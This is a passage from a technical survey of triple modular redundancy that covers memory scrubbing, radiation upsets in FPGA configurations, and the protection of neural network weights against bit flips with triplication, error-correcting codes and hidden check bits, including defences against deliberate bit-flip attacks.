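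Irregular scrubbing has a similar effect. Saleh, Serrano and Patel analysed both regular and random intervals in *Reliability of scrubbing recovery-techniques for memory systems* (1990). By the formula above, exponentially distributed intervals produce twice as many uncorrectable errors as regular intervals of the same average length, because the risk in each interval grows with the square of its length.

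Saleh and colleagues studied memory with an error-correcting code that repairs one wrong bit per word and detects two. Trikarenos uses such a code and stores each 32-bit word in 39 bits. Two flipped bits in the same word cannot be corrected, and 39 bits form 741 possible pairs. Triplicating the word takes 96 bits, but only 96 pairs are harmful, three for each original bit. Triplication therefore leaves about an eighth as many uncorrectable errors at the same scrubbing interval. Scrubbing the coded memory eight times as often can make up the difference, and the code needs 22 percent more memory, compared with 200 percent for triplication. The code also reports a double error, which a voter would pass on as correct.

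For small computers in the 1970s, Wakerly preferred triplicating memory to using an error-correcting code. Triplication added 16 bits to each 8-bit word instead of the four a code required, but voters were simpler than a decoder, and three separate memories also protected against failures in the address circuits.

### Disturbances that affect several copies

The calculations for scrubbing leave out common-mode failures, which more frequent scrubbing does not help against. According to Cannon, Keller and colleagues, the usual models of triplication with repair leave them out too. In the example, the three copies undergo about 13,000 flips in five years. If one flip in a million also corrupted the same bit in a second copy, that would add about 0.013 uncorrectable errors, a thousand times as many as hourly scrubbing leaves. Scrubbing more than once every few weeks would then gain very little.

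Lightning, which Koenig and Holt name as a source of soft errors, could easily affect all three computers in the same installation. Lockstep increases the danger because the processors are all executing the same instruction and may fail in the same way. Kim and Shin, in *Sequencing Tasks to Minimize the Effects of Near-Coincident Faults*, propose running the three copies of each task at different times, so that a disturbance interrupts different tasks on different modules. The system must then wait for the last copy to finish before voting, whereas Koenig and Holt's comparator could detect a mismatch within a microsecond.

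## Triplicated circuits on programmable chips exposed to radiation

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made as a grid of general-purpose parts, which the user later configures into a specific circuit. Engineers like FPGAs for spacecraft and particle physics experiments because they can change the circuit after installation. However, a particle that hits an FPGA can also change the circuit, whereas in an ordinary processor it can corrupt only the data.

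### A circuit stored in memory

An FPGA does most of its logic in lookup tables. A table with three inputs stores eight bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit for the combination it receives. Storing 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the inputs 000 to 111 makes it a majority voter. If a particle flips the fourth bit, the table wrongly outputs 0 for the input 011 but is still correct for the other seven combinations.

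Flip-flops next to the lookup tables hold data from one clock cycle to the next, and programmable switches, controlled by more stored bits, connect the wires between them. The bits that define the circuit make up the configuration memory, and most of them control wiring. *On the Optimal Design of Triple Modular Redundancy Logic for SRAM-based FPGAs* (Lima Kastensmidt, Sterpone and colleagues, 2007) examined a digital filter in which 82.9 percent of the bits controlled general routing and only 7.4 percent filled lookup tables. A typical upset therefore cuts a connection or joins two wires that should be separate.

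The circuit then stays wrong, as it would after a permanent fault, but the hardware is undamaged, and rewriting the configuration repairs the circuit. Scrubbing rewrites the configuration continually while the chip runs. The chips in this section store their configuration in static memory (SRAM), which is vulnerable to such upsets. Some other FPGAs use flash memory, which *Neutron Radiation Tests of the NEORV32 RISC-V SoC on Flash-Based FPGAs* describes as generally immune to them.

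### Why measured gains fall short of the formula

Triplication with scrubbing should work extremely well on such a chip. Let λ be the failure rate of one copy and μ the rate at which scrubbing repairs a failed copy. The three copies suffer a first failure at a rate of 3λ. After that, either scrubbing repairs the bad copy, at rate μ, or one of the other two fails, at rate 2λ, and the system goes down. The mean time to failure is

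(5λ + μ) / 6λ²

A single copy lasts 1/λ on average, so with fast repair triplication extends the time to failure by a factor of about μ/6λ.

In *Strategies for Removing Common Mode Failures From TMR Designs*, Cannon, Keller and colleagues (2019) considered a processor that would fail about once in 501 days in a high orbit. They calculated that triplication with repair would increase its mean time to failure by a factor of 120,000. (They give the repair rate as one per second, but the result matches one per minute.) Experiments had measured improvements by factors of only 10 to 100.

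The formula leaves out common-mode failures, which a single flipped bit can cause on an FPGA. If they occur at a rate λc, the factor becomes approximately

1 / (6λ/μ + λc/λ)

The gain cannot exceed λ/λc, however fast the scrubbing. If common-mode failures are one-eightieth as frequent as failures of a single copy, scrubbing the example processor once a day on average gives a gain of about 41, once an hour gives 77, and once a minute gives 80. Only a change to the circuit's layout can raise the gain further.

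### How one bit reaches two copies

A short between two wires in the same copy does no harm, because the other two copies outvote the faulty one. A short between wires in different copies is dangerous because it can make two of the three outputs wrong.

Cannon and colleagues looked for the bits responsible by deliberately flipping bits, a method called fault injection, and traced 92 percent of the failures to clock wires. An FPGA routes signals through selectors that connect one of several incoming wires to an outgoing one. In their example, one flipped bit in a selector connects copy 1's clock to a data wire of copy 3, and copy 2's clock to one of copy 2's own data wires. Copies 1 and 2 both lose a clean clock, so the vote fails. Each copy had its own clock, which protects the circuit against the loss of any one clock, but the three clock wires still passed through the same small areas of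 the chip.

The other 8 percent came from blocks that contained lookup tables from different copies. A single bit sets the operating mode of a whole block, so flipping that bit can corrupt all the lookup tables in the block.

### Voters as barriers

One defence is to vote more often inside the circuit. Suppose a short joins a wire in copy 1 of a multiplier to a wire in copy 2 of the adder it feeds. If the only voters are at the final output, copies 1 and 2 both reach them with errors. Voters placed between the multiplier and the adder also correct the multiplier's error before it reaches the adder, so only copy 2 of the adder is wrong and the next voters can outvote it.

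Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues tested how many such barriers a circuit needs. They built five versions of a filter made of eleven multipliers, ten adders and ten registers (rows of flip-flops). One version was unprotected, and the other four were triplicated with voters in different places. In each version, they flipped between 5,100 and 19,401 of the bits it used, one at a time, and compared the output with that of an unprotected copy.

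The table gives area in slices, small groups of lookup tables and flip-flops. Its last column takes into account that particles hit the triplicated filters more often, because those filters use 3.3 to 3.7 times as many configuration bits.

| Version of the filter | Area in slices | Estimated speed | Flips that caused a wrong answer | Reduction in failures under equal radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
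| One copy | 150 | 154 MHz | 97.1% | none |
| Three copies, voters only at the output | 476 | 154 MHz | 12.6% | 2.2 times |
| Voters also at the registers | 498 | 153 MHz | 1.56% | 18 times |
| Voters also after each multiplier-adder pair | 504 | 137 MHz | 0.98% | 27 times |
| Voters also after every multiplier and every adder | 560 | 123 MHz | 4.03% | 7 times |

Triplicating a circuit with a single vote at the end barely doubles its reliability and takes more than three times the area. Adding voters at the registers uses 22 more slices and provides most of the benefit.

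The version with the most voters does worse than the two with fewer, probably because every voter needs a wire from each of the three copies. More voters bring the copies into contact in more places, where one flip can join them. In the 1962 analysis, too many voters were harmful because voters themselves fail. That isn't the reason here, since no flip in a lookup table defeated any of the triplicated filters, except possibly the one with unvoted registers.

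This experiment did not test physical isolation of the copies, although Flad and colleagues cite it as evidence that isolation cut failures from 5,321 to 727. Harmful flips had 5,321 effects in the unprotected filter, after 5,100 injected faults, and 727 in the filter with the most voters, after 17,515 injected faults.

*Reliability Analysis of TMR Configurations in SRAM-Based FPGAs Using Static Evaluation* (Nicolini, De Sio and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 400 accumulated bit flips in a satellite transmitter design. Triplicating the whole design, with triplicated voters, gave the best reliability, while triplicating it module by module, also with triplicated voters, gave the worst reliability of the protected versions. I would not rely too heavily on that ranking.

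The results are preliminary. The published resource figures are nearly identical for the plain and triplicated versions, which is hard to explain if the triplicated version contains three full copies of the circuit.

### Feedback loops, and triplicating only those

Scrubbing repairs the circuit but not the data in its flip-flops, as Wirthlin (2016) points out in slides on triplication. Wrong values matter little where new data soon replace them, but a counter or any other feedback loop still has the resynchronization problem that Wakerly analysed.

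The remedy is to put voters inside the loop. Each copy of the counter then adds 1 to the majority of the three current counts instead of to its own. Once scrubbing has repaired the logic, the stray copy matches the other two again on the next clock cycle. Designers triplicate these voters as well.

Since lasting errors arise in feedback loops, a designer short of space can triplicate only those and accept brief errors elsewhere. According to Flad and colleagues, Pratt and others did this in 2006, and their design grew by 40 percent, from 5,746 to 8,036 slices. Full triplication adds at least 200 percent. Triplicating only the feedback loops suits a circuit that processes a stream of images or radio signals, where a few bad values do little harm, but not one whose every output triggers an action. Designers can also choose what to triplicate by other criteria. *Partial TMR for Improving the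 Soft Error Reliability* (2021) compares 25 ways of choosing, using both neutrons and fault injection.

### Keeping the copies apart

The software that lays out an FPGA design normally places connected parts close together to make the circuit fast. It has no reason to keep three copies separate, and voters, which connect to all three, pull them together. Cannon and colleagues tried three ways of correcting this:

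- Incremental routing leaves the parts in place and reroutes the wires wherever one bit could join the clocks of two copies.
- Incremental placement swaps parts between neighbouring areas until no area contains more than one copy's clock, and then lets the manufacturer's software route the wires.
- Striping reserves every third column of the chip for the same copy, so that no two copies share a logic block.

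Their test circuit contained 256 instances of a small weather-station controller on a chip with 28-nanometre features. They triplicated everything, including the inputs and outputs. They ran five pairs of boards at once, with one board in each pair in a neutron beam at Los Alamos and the other running the same circuit as a reference. A scrubber checked and corrected each chip's configuration about every two seconds.

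| Triplicated version | Reduction in failures, single-bit fault injection | Reduction in failures, neutron beam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layout | 730 times | 80 times |
| Incremental routing | 830 times | not tested |
| Incremental placement | 10,000 times | 400 times |
| Striping | about 50,000 times or more | 130 times |

In fault injection, no single bit could make the striped circuit fail, and only three could make the circuit with incremental placement fail. The beam results were far less impressive, and there the circuit with incremental placement did better than the striped one. However, it failed only twice. If it had been no better than the striped circuit, about six failures would have been expected, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in 20. The experiment shows that separation helps, but it leaves some doubt about which method is best.

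### One particle, several bits

Cannon and colleagues replayed the failures to find out why the beam did so much more damage than fault injection. The scrubber had logged every flipped bit, so they could flip the same bits again without the beam and look for the smallest set that still caused a failure. They reproduced 24 of the striped circuit's 28 failures, and each of those 24 required at least two flipped bits.

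In 18 of the 24, a single particle had flipped neighbouring memory cells, which is called a multiple-bit upset. In the other six, separate particles had struck within the same two-second scrubbing cycle, which is common in an intense beam but rare in normal use. Without those six, the gain rises from 130 to 160 times for striping and from 400 to 700 times for incremental placement, though the 700 figure is based on a single remaining failure.

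Nearly all the bits involved were ones that controlled wiring. Striping spreads each copy over the whole chip, so it needs longer connections, and the copies' wires have to cross even though their logic is separate. This probably explains why striping was more vulnerable than the injection results suggested.

Multiple-bit upsets become more common as memory cells shrink. Flad and colleagues cite tests by Quinn and others in which these upsets made up 21 percent of all upsets on a chip with 150-nanometre features and 59 percent on one with 65-nanometre features. *Radiation-Induced Domain Crossing Events in Xilinx FPGAs* reports a similar rise across four chip families, from 7.5 percent in the oldest to nearly 50 percent in the newest. It also reports up to five times as many multiple-bit upsets when the particles arrive at an angle. These tests used heavy ions, which leave a much denser trail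 of charge than most particles, so the percentages do not apply to neutrons at ground level.

Flipping two bits at once is more dangerous to a triplicated circuit than flipping one. Flad and colleagues cite laser tests and layout analysis by Sterpone and others, in which two-bit upsets corrupted triplicated circuits about 400 times as often as single-bit upsets did. Even if only one upset in a hundred flipped two bits, these double flips would cause about four times as many failures as all the single flips together. A test that flips one bit at a time can therefore make a triplicated design look much safer than it is.

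### The price in area and speed

Three copies of a circuit on an FPGA usually take more than three times the space. The weather station circuit grew from 25,542 to 104,066 logic cells, a factor of 4.1. Wilson, Wirthlin and Baker tested five triplicated processors in a neutron beam and measured reliability gains of up to 75 times. Triplication required up to 4.8 times the resources and reduced clock speed by an average of 12.4 percent.

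Triplicating every gate adds even more overhead. Flad and colleagues cite a 2002 demonstration by Habinc in which the logic grew by a factor of 4.5 to 7.5 and the speed fell by about half. The finest division was not the most reliable in the filter experiment, so there is little reason to triplicate every gate on an SRAM-based chip.

Better placement adds almost no logic, but it can slow the circuit. Incremental placement and striping left the clock frequency of the triplicated weather station circuit nearly unchanged, while incremental routing reduced it considerably. Flad and colleagues describe an earlier layout tool, RoRA, that kept the copies in separate regions. Its circuits were up to 85 times more tolerant of upsets than ordinary triplicated circuits and took no extra area, but they were 22 percent slower on average.

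### Clocks, inputs and other shared parts

Placing the copies apart does not protect a part that exists only once, such as a shared input pin. Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues therefore recommend giving each copy its own pins. In *Neutron Radiation Testing of a TMR VexRiscv Soft Processor on SRAM-Based FPGAs*, Wilson, Larsen and colleagues (2021) tested a triplicated processor that can run Linux. They identified multiple-bit upsets and inputs and outputs that were not triplicated as possible causes of the remaining failures.

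*Improving Fault Tolerance* (Wilson, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design with a triplicated main clock, better placement of voters and input flip-flops, and striping. Together these changes extended the time to failure by a factor of 1.54, bringing the total gain over the unprotected processor to a factor of 22.8. That is much less than the weather station circuit achieved, and a complete computer has many more parts that are hard to copy.

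Adding a fourth copy does not prevent faults that affect several copies. Two experiments with four-copy FPGA processors spent 13 months on the International Space Station, and one of them had a fault in several processor cores at once. *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory* attributes the fault to a probable particle strike on a voter or on the configuration memory.

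Newer chips combine an FPGA with ordinary processors, and the two exchange data over a shared interconnect. Darvishi (2026), in *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption*, exposed such a chip to neutrons while its processor exchanged data with several copies of a circuit. About 2.48 million transfers were correct. In 21 cases the transfer stalled or never finished, and in 14 the chip reported an error. There was also silent data corruption, in which a wrong value arrived with no sign of an error. Because all the copies depend on the same interconnect, a fault there can affect them all before any vote.

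Darvishi also measured signal delays caused by flipped bits. A flipped bit can attach an unused piece of wire to a working connection, which slows the signal. If the signal arrives too late for the clock, the receiving flip-flop may store the wrong value. A check that looks only for broken or joined wires would miss these delays. To detect them, Darvishi placed ring oscillators near the interconnect, which are loops of logic and wire that oscillate more slowly when their wiring slows down. During irradiation, the frequency of some oscillators dropped abruptly and stayed low, while others did not change.

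### A beam test on a 7-nanometre chip

Gonzalez Villafranca and Ferrer (2026), in *Characterisation of AMD Versal FPGA Transceivers Under Heavy Ion Radiation*, report testing a more recent chip, the commercial counterpart of a model that AMD sells for use in space. They bombarded it with xenon ions at the GANIL accelerator in France in autumn 2024 while it sent data over several high-speed links. The chip's built-in scrubber, which runs on three dedicated processors, repaired configuration upsets in about 15 milliseconds.

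The transceivers, the fixed circuits that send and receive the signals, were the most sensitive parts, with errors about ten times as frequent as in the programmable logic that controlled a link. Triplicating that logic does not protect the transceivers, but the communication protocol, SpaceFibre, does so by resending data that arrive damaged. It recovered without loss from every transceiver error except the few that required reprogramming the chip. This reduced the observed error rate about a thousandfold, and about 99 percent of the recoveries took less than five microseconds. For a data link that can tolerate that delay, resending requires much less hardware than adding a second and third transceiver.

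Triplication did help in the programmable logic. It covered about 88 percent of one link's logic, and the improvement was close to what that coverage would suggest. If the unprotected 12 percent caused all the remaining errors, the error rate would fall by a factor of about eight. Gonzalez Villafranca and Ferrer say the figure still needs confirmation, and they expect a fully triplicated link to be almost immune to upsets in the programmable logic. That seems optimistic, because multiple-bit upsets defeated the weather station circuit even though it was fully triplicated, carefully laid out and built on a chip with much larger features.

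## Storing three copies of a neural network's weights

A trained neural network's weights stay unchanged in memory for months, and the network uses them on every input. A flipped bit in a weight can therefore affect every answer until the system rewrites that weight, whereas one in an input image affects at most one answer. Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, proposed keeping three copies of the weights in on-chip memory. Each time the network fetches a weight, a voter takes the majority of the three copies.

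In this design, the module that is triplicated is a stored weight. The network does its arithmetic only once, so an error in a multiplication goes uncorrected. If bit flips are frequent, the design also needs scrubbing, which periodically corrects the stored copies.

### The search for the worst flip

Earlier tests had mostly flipped a sample of bits and averaged the damage. Yan and colleagues argued that safety-critical uses depend on the worst case. They flipped one bit of one weight, measured the network's accuracy on a set of test images, and repeated this for other bits and weights. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest loss of accuracy from any single flip.

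They tested three image classifiers. The table gives the results for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network that sorts small pictures into 100 classes. Each number is the worst loss in percentage points.

| Flipped bit | First layer | First block | Second block | Third block | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 28.09 | 6.43 | 2.08 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Highest exponent bit | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 |
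| Highest fraction bit | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In one network, a single flip in the highest exponent bit, in any layer, can lower accuracy by 70 points to about 1 percent, the same as guessing among 100 classes. The same kind of flip lowered accuracy by 70 and 80 points in the other two networks. A fraction flip never lowered accuracy by a full point in any of the three. Sign flips lowered it by up to 28 points in ResNet-56 but by at most 4.4 in the other two.

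These are the worst weights in each layer, and the table doesn't show how common they are. ResNet-56's first layer has only about 400 weights, so a random particle will rarely hit one of their sign bits.

### One weight, bit by bit

The bits of a weight differ greatly in how much they affect its value. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (Huang, Siegel and Jiang, 2020) uses the example of 0.0107421875, which has a sign bit of 0, an exponent field of 01111000 (120 in decimal), and a fraction that starts with 011. The table shows the result of flipping one bit at a time.

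| Flipped bit | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.0107 |
| Exponent, highest bit | 0 to 1 | 3.7 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent, second bit | 1 to 0 | 5.8 × 10⁻²² |
| Exponent, third bit | 1 to 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 1 to 0 | 0.00000016 |
| Exponent, fifth bit | 1 to 0 | 0.000042 |
| Exponent, sixth bit | 0 to 1 | 0.17 |
| Exponent, seventh bit | 0 to 1 | 0.043 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 0 to 1 | 0.021 |
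| Fraction, highest bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0146 |
| Fraction, lowest bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0107421884 |

The direction of the flip matters as much as the position. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight, by 2¹²⁸ for the highest bit. When the network multiplies this enormous weight by its input and adds the result to a sum, the other terms become negligible. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, at worst to almost nothing, which is like deleting one connection out of millions.

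Huang and colleagues confirmed this on ResNet-18, a related image classifier with about 11.7 million weights. Accuracy barely changed when they turned up to 1 percent of the 1s into 0s, but it collapsed when they turned 0s into 1s. In that network, the highest exponent bit was 0 in every weight, and the next two were nearly always 1. An error in those two bits would therefore almost always turn a 1 into a 0, so they hardly need protection, even though they stand for larger factors than the bits below them.

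Yan and colleagues found that flipping the highest exponent bit does the most damage. This bit is 0 whenever a weight lies between −2 and 2. If all of a network's weights are in that range, the bit needs no copies, because the hardware can read it as 0 whatever the memory contains. No single flip elsewhere in the word can then push the weight outside that range.

In shorter number formats, the damage from a flipped bit depends on the number of exponent bits. The 16-bit format float16 has five, so a flip in the highest one multiplies a value by 65,536. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has eight, so the factor is again 2¹²⁸. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) accordingly rates bfloat16 as more vulnerable than float16 in language models. Even in float16, a flip in the highest exponent bit during a calculation reduced one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions to 63 percent, while flips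 in other positions left it at 80 percent or more.

In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues tested 16 models, including image generators and language models, by flipping the same bit in every value of the part under test. Flipping any of the lowest 15 of the 23 fraction bits in a 32-bit number caused little loss of quality, as did flipping any of the lowest four of seven in bfloat16. They injected most of these errors into intermediate results, and their proposed hardware still gives the weights full protection.

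### How often a flip happens

Yan and colleagues start from a published rate for neutrons at ground level, 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ flips per bit per nanosecond. They conclude that a network with more than 10 million weights has a 10 percent chance of at least one flip in a month. Their own rate gives a much higher figure. A 30-day month has 2.59 × 10¹⁵ nanoseconds, and 10 million 32-bit weights occupy 3.2 × 10⁸ bits. The expected number of flips is

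1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ × 2.59 × 10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1

The chance of at least one is then 1 − e⁻¹·¹, or about 67 percent. A 10 percent chance would correspond to a network of about one million weights. The rate is also on the high side, nearly five times the one Wang and Agrawal give for on-chip memory.

Most of these flips do no harm. Only one bit in 32 is a highest exponent bit, so in a network of this size, one of those bits would flip about every 29 months. The owner of a single device might accept that risk, but 1,000 devices would have about 34 such flips a month.

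### Triplicating only some of the bits

Because so few bits matter, Yan and colleagues also considered triplicating only the sensitive ones. For ResNet-56, they report that this reduces the worst loss from a single flip to 2.08 points with an overhead of 24 percent. That overhead is measured relative to full triplication, which adds 64 bits to every 32-bit weight, so the selective version adds about 15 bits per weight and increases memory by 48 percent.

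Fifteen extra bits can hold two more copies of seven or eight bits, about the size of the exponent field. The remaining loss of 2.08 points equals the loss from the worst sign flip in the second block of layers, so the selection evidently leaves those sign bits unprotected.

Designers can also choose whole layers or individual weights to triplicate. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, triplicates the weights that most affect the output.

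### Seven check bits instead of two more copies

An error-correcting code (ECC) can repair a flipped bit with far less extra memory than triplication. Yan and colleagues proposed an alternative to triplication that uses an ECC based on the Hamming code, in which each check bit stores the parity of a different group of bits.

Four data bits and three check bits fill seven positions, numbered 1 to 7. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

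| Check bit | Positions that must contain an even number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The data 1011 become 0110011. If a particle flips position 6, the memory holds 0110001. Check 1 still passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail. Their numbers add up to 6, the position of the error, so the decoder flips that bit back.

With r check bits there are 2ʳ patterns of passed and failed checks. To correct any single flip among d data bits and r check bits, the code needs a pattern for each position and one for "no error":

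2ʳ ≥ d + r + 1

A Hamming code needs two check bits for one data bit, and the resulting code is three copies of that bit. Triplication is therefore the smallest and least efficient Hamming code. Three check bits cover four data bits, and six cover 57. A 32-bit word needs six, and a seventh lets the decoder distinguish two flips from one. The resulting 39-bit word, the size used in the Trikarenos chip, has seven extra bits, compared with 64 for triplication.

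The code needs more logic and time than triplication. A voter uses four gates per bit and works on each bit separately, while a decoder must read the whole word, calculate every check and use the pattern of failed checks to locate the wrong bit before correcting it. For a block of 100 bits, Yan and colleagues estimate that the code needs 3.5 percent of the extra memory that triplication does, but about 3.5 times as much logic. A network can use the same few decoders for all of its millions of weights, so the extra memory usually matters more than the extra logic.

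### When each method fails

The table compares the two methods for one 32-bit weight.

| Damage | Three copies with a vote on each bit | One copy with seven check bits |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | corrected | corrected |
| Two flips in one copy | corrected | detected but not corrected |
| Flips in the same bit of two copies | wrong value without warning | does not arise |
| One complete copy scrambled | corrected | detected about 69 percent of the time |

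The last figure comes from counting the possible outcomes of the seven checks. Of the 128 outcomes, 39 indicate a single flipped bit and one indicates no error. If the whole word is random, the decoder therefore treats the error as a single flipped bit in about 30 percent of cases, changes that bit and leaves the word wrong.

At natural upset rates, two flips in one word are extremely rare. At the rate Yan and colleagues used, and without scrubbing, 10 million weights would be expected to accumulate 0.0000017 uncorrectable errors in a year with triplication and 0.000013 with the code. Protecting stored weights against random single flips is therefore hardly a reason to keep three copies.

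Damage to many neighbouring bits at once is a better argument for triplication. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory of current graphics processors, which has two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. One faulty driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits of a block together, which a code that corrects single bits can't repair. During 54 days of training a large language model on 16,384 processors, Meta recorded 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors, or one every 18 hours. Three copies in separate memory chips would survive a faulty driver in one chip.

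Once a network is trained, detecting damage to its weights is usually enough, because the system can reload them from another copy. With 16 check bits for 256 data bits, the decoder misclassifies heavy damage as a single bit flip in only about 0.4 percent of cases. Two copies with good check bits can therefore replace three. IBM duplicated the Saturn computer's memory and triplicated only its logic for the same reason. A third copy is useful mainly where the system cannot wait for the weights to reload.

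Triplication also works better than simple codes when a large share of all bits is wrong. The table gives the share of bits still wrong after correction, assuming that bits flip independently.

| Bits wrong before correction | Three copies (200% extra memory) | 8 check bits per 64 bits (12.5%) | Long code (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.007% | practically none |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.0003% |

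The long code, which Huang and colleagues used, corrects up to 115 errors in a block of 8,191 bits. At an error rate of 1 percent, it leaves about a hundredth as many wrong bits as triplication. It needs a ninth of the extra memory but a much more elaborate decoder. Huang and colleagues kept ResNet-18 accurate with check bits amounting to about 4 percent of the weights' memory by protecting only the bits that matter, which they chose separately for each layer.

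Engineers plan for error rates this high when they lower a chip's supply voltage to save energy, or when they use storage that wears out. Particles at ground level cause errors too slowly to produce such rates. At the rate Yan and colleagues give, memory would take about 24,000 years to reach 0.1 percent.

### Check bits hidden in the weights

Even 12.5 percent more memory can be too much for a small device. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, found a way to store the check bits without extra memory. Their networks' weights are 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. In the nine image classifiers they examined, more than 99 percent of the weights were smaller than 64 in absolute value.

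In a number that small, the second bit always repeats the sign bit. For example, 19 is 00010011 and −19 is 11101101. The second bit therefore carries no information and can hold a check bit. Seven of the eight weights in each group are small, so they can hold seven check bits, which protect the group's other 57 bits. When the weights are read, the decoder corrects any single flip in the group and then copies the sign bit of each small weight back into its second bit.

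The method requires large weights to occur only at a fixed position in each group of eight, but they occur at every position. Guan and colleagues solved this by retraining the network and, after each training step, limiting the first seven weights of every group to the range −64 to 63, so that only the eighth could be larger. The accuracy of SqueezeNet, a small network for mobile devices, dropped from 57 to 12 percent the first time this was done but recovered completely after about four passes through the training images.

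They then flipped random bits in the weights. These are the average drops in accuracy for ResNet-18:

| Protection | Extra memory | Drop with 0.01% of bits wrong | Drop with 0.1% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.35% | 72.96% |
| One parity bit per weight, with damaged weights set to zero | 12.5% | 0.59% | 4.35% |
| Ordinary code, 8 check bits per 64 bits | 12.5% | −0.03% | 2.80% |
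| Hidden check bits | 0 | −0.08% | 2.96% |

The network's listed accuracy was only 69 percent, so the drop of 72.96 percent cannot be in percentage points, and the figures are probably relative. Either way, the hidden code does as well as the ordinary one. Guan and colleagues did not test triplication. With 0.1 percent of bits flipped, triplication would leave about three wrong bits in a million, and unprotected networks lost almost no accuracy with that few errors.

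Later methods hide stronger codes. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the highest three or four bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of the other layers, without retraining. In the paper's comparison, when bursts of errors corrupt 6 percent of the bits, SANAI preserves 97 percent of the original accuracy, the best earlier hidden code 94 percent, and an early method that sets damaged weights to zero 1 percent. The results for the older methods come from different copies of the networks, so SANAI's small lead over the best of them is weak evidence that it works better.

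SANAI assumes in its main results that errors strike only the protected layers and never the layers that hold the check bits. This makes the task much easier, because a plain second copy of the data stored in those error-free layers would always be right. For 48 data bits, that copy would also take less space than the stronger of SANAI's two codes, which uses 88 check bits, nearly as many as the 96 extra bits that triplication needs. In a fairer test, errors also struck the layers with the check bits. With 12 percent of the bits wrong, ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 89 percent on a ten-class task, compared with 95 percent undamaged and 11 percent unprotected. Triplication would leave 4 percent of the bits wrong at that error rate.

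Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, object that if a network can do without the bits used to hide check bits, the designer of a small device could have removed them to save memory. This is a good argument against using the lowest bits of long weights. It applies less to the method of Guan and colleagues, because common software for running compressed networks works mainly with full 8-bit numbers.

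### A second network that checks the answers

ESupNNet checks the network's output rather than its weights. An image classifier gives every possible class a score, and the scores follow regular patterns. In a small network for handwritten digits, an image of a 5 usually also gets fairly high scores for 3, 8 and 9. When Cano-Páez and colleagues flipped a bit that made the network classify a 5 as a 7, the score for 6 was among the highest, although it is normally the lowest for a 7.

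A small second network learns to recognize such irregular patterns. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained it on the scores of intact and deliberately damaged classifiers. It increases the number of parameters by 0.32 to 1.13 percent and requires no changes to the classifier. In tests with single flips on five classifiers, it caught 91 to 95 percent of the resulting wrong answers.

However, ESupNNet only detects errors. After an alarm, the system has to reload the weights and process the image again. The second network also raised false alarms on between 2.6 and 12 percent of correct answers. For ResNet-50 the rate was 3.8 percent, so a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would set off about one false alarm every second. Half of the test cases were wrong answers, but in normal use the weights are intact nearly all the time, so nearly every alarm would be false. The tests flipped bits in 16-bit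 fixed-point numbers, which cannot produce the enormous weights that made exponent flips so destructive in Yan and colleagues' work.

Ordinary check bits detect any single-bit flip in a weight and raise no alarm when the memory is intact. A circuit that Rahaman and colleagues designed for this purpose increased the area of a small neural-network processor by 0.41 percent. ESupNNet is mainly useful where engineers can see a classifier's scores but cannot change how its weights are stored or read.

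### Flips that an attacker chooses

The calculations so far assume that flips are random and independent, which isn't true when somebody causes them on purpose. Suppose that one bit flips among 10 million triplicated 32-bit weights. The chance that the next random flip hits the same bit in another copy is about one in 480 million. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip would target that bit, so triplication raises the number of flips needed to corrupt a weight from one to two.

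An attacker can also target the most sensitive weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small language model with 0.03 percent of its weight bits, about 200,000, flipped at random. The model failed badly in only 26 of 500 trials. By contrast, Rahaman and colleagues found that ten chosen flips in a much larger language model reduced its score on a multiple-choice exam from 71 to 27 percent, barely better than guessing.

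Error-correcting codes have a similar weakness, because they can correct only a limited number of errors in each block of memory. Attacks tend to concentrate on a few sensitive weights, which often lie close together in memory and share a block. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips put more errors in 22 blocks than the code could correct, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95 to 10 percent. Rahaman and colleagues then used a secret key to decide which weights share a block. The same 500 flips left at most three errors in any block, which the code could correct, and accuracy returned to 95 percent.

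The code repairs only the weights it covers. In a version of ResNet-18 trained on a larger set of images, it protected 10 percent of the weights and repaired all the damage to them, but the network's accuracy stayed at 1.5 percent because the attack had also changed some of the other 90 percent.

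## Triplicating only the most sensitive parts of a neural network

Keeping three copies of a neural network's weights leaves its arithmetic unprotected. Triplicating the whole network protects both, but takes about three times the hardware or computing time. Much of that protection is unnecessary because most faults never change the network's answer. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts where faults do change the answer and triplicated only those.

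### How a network absorbs errors

In an image classifier, a wrong intermediate value has to get through several steps before it can affect the answer:

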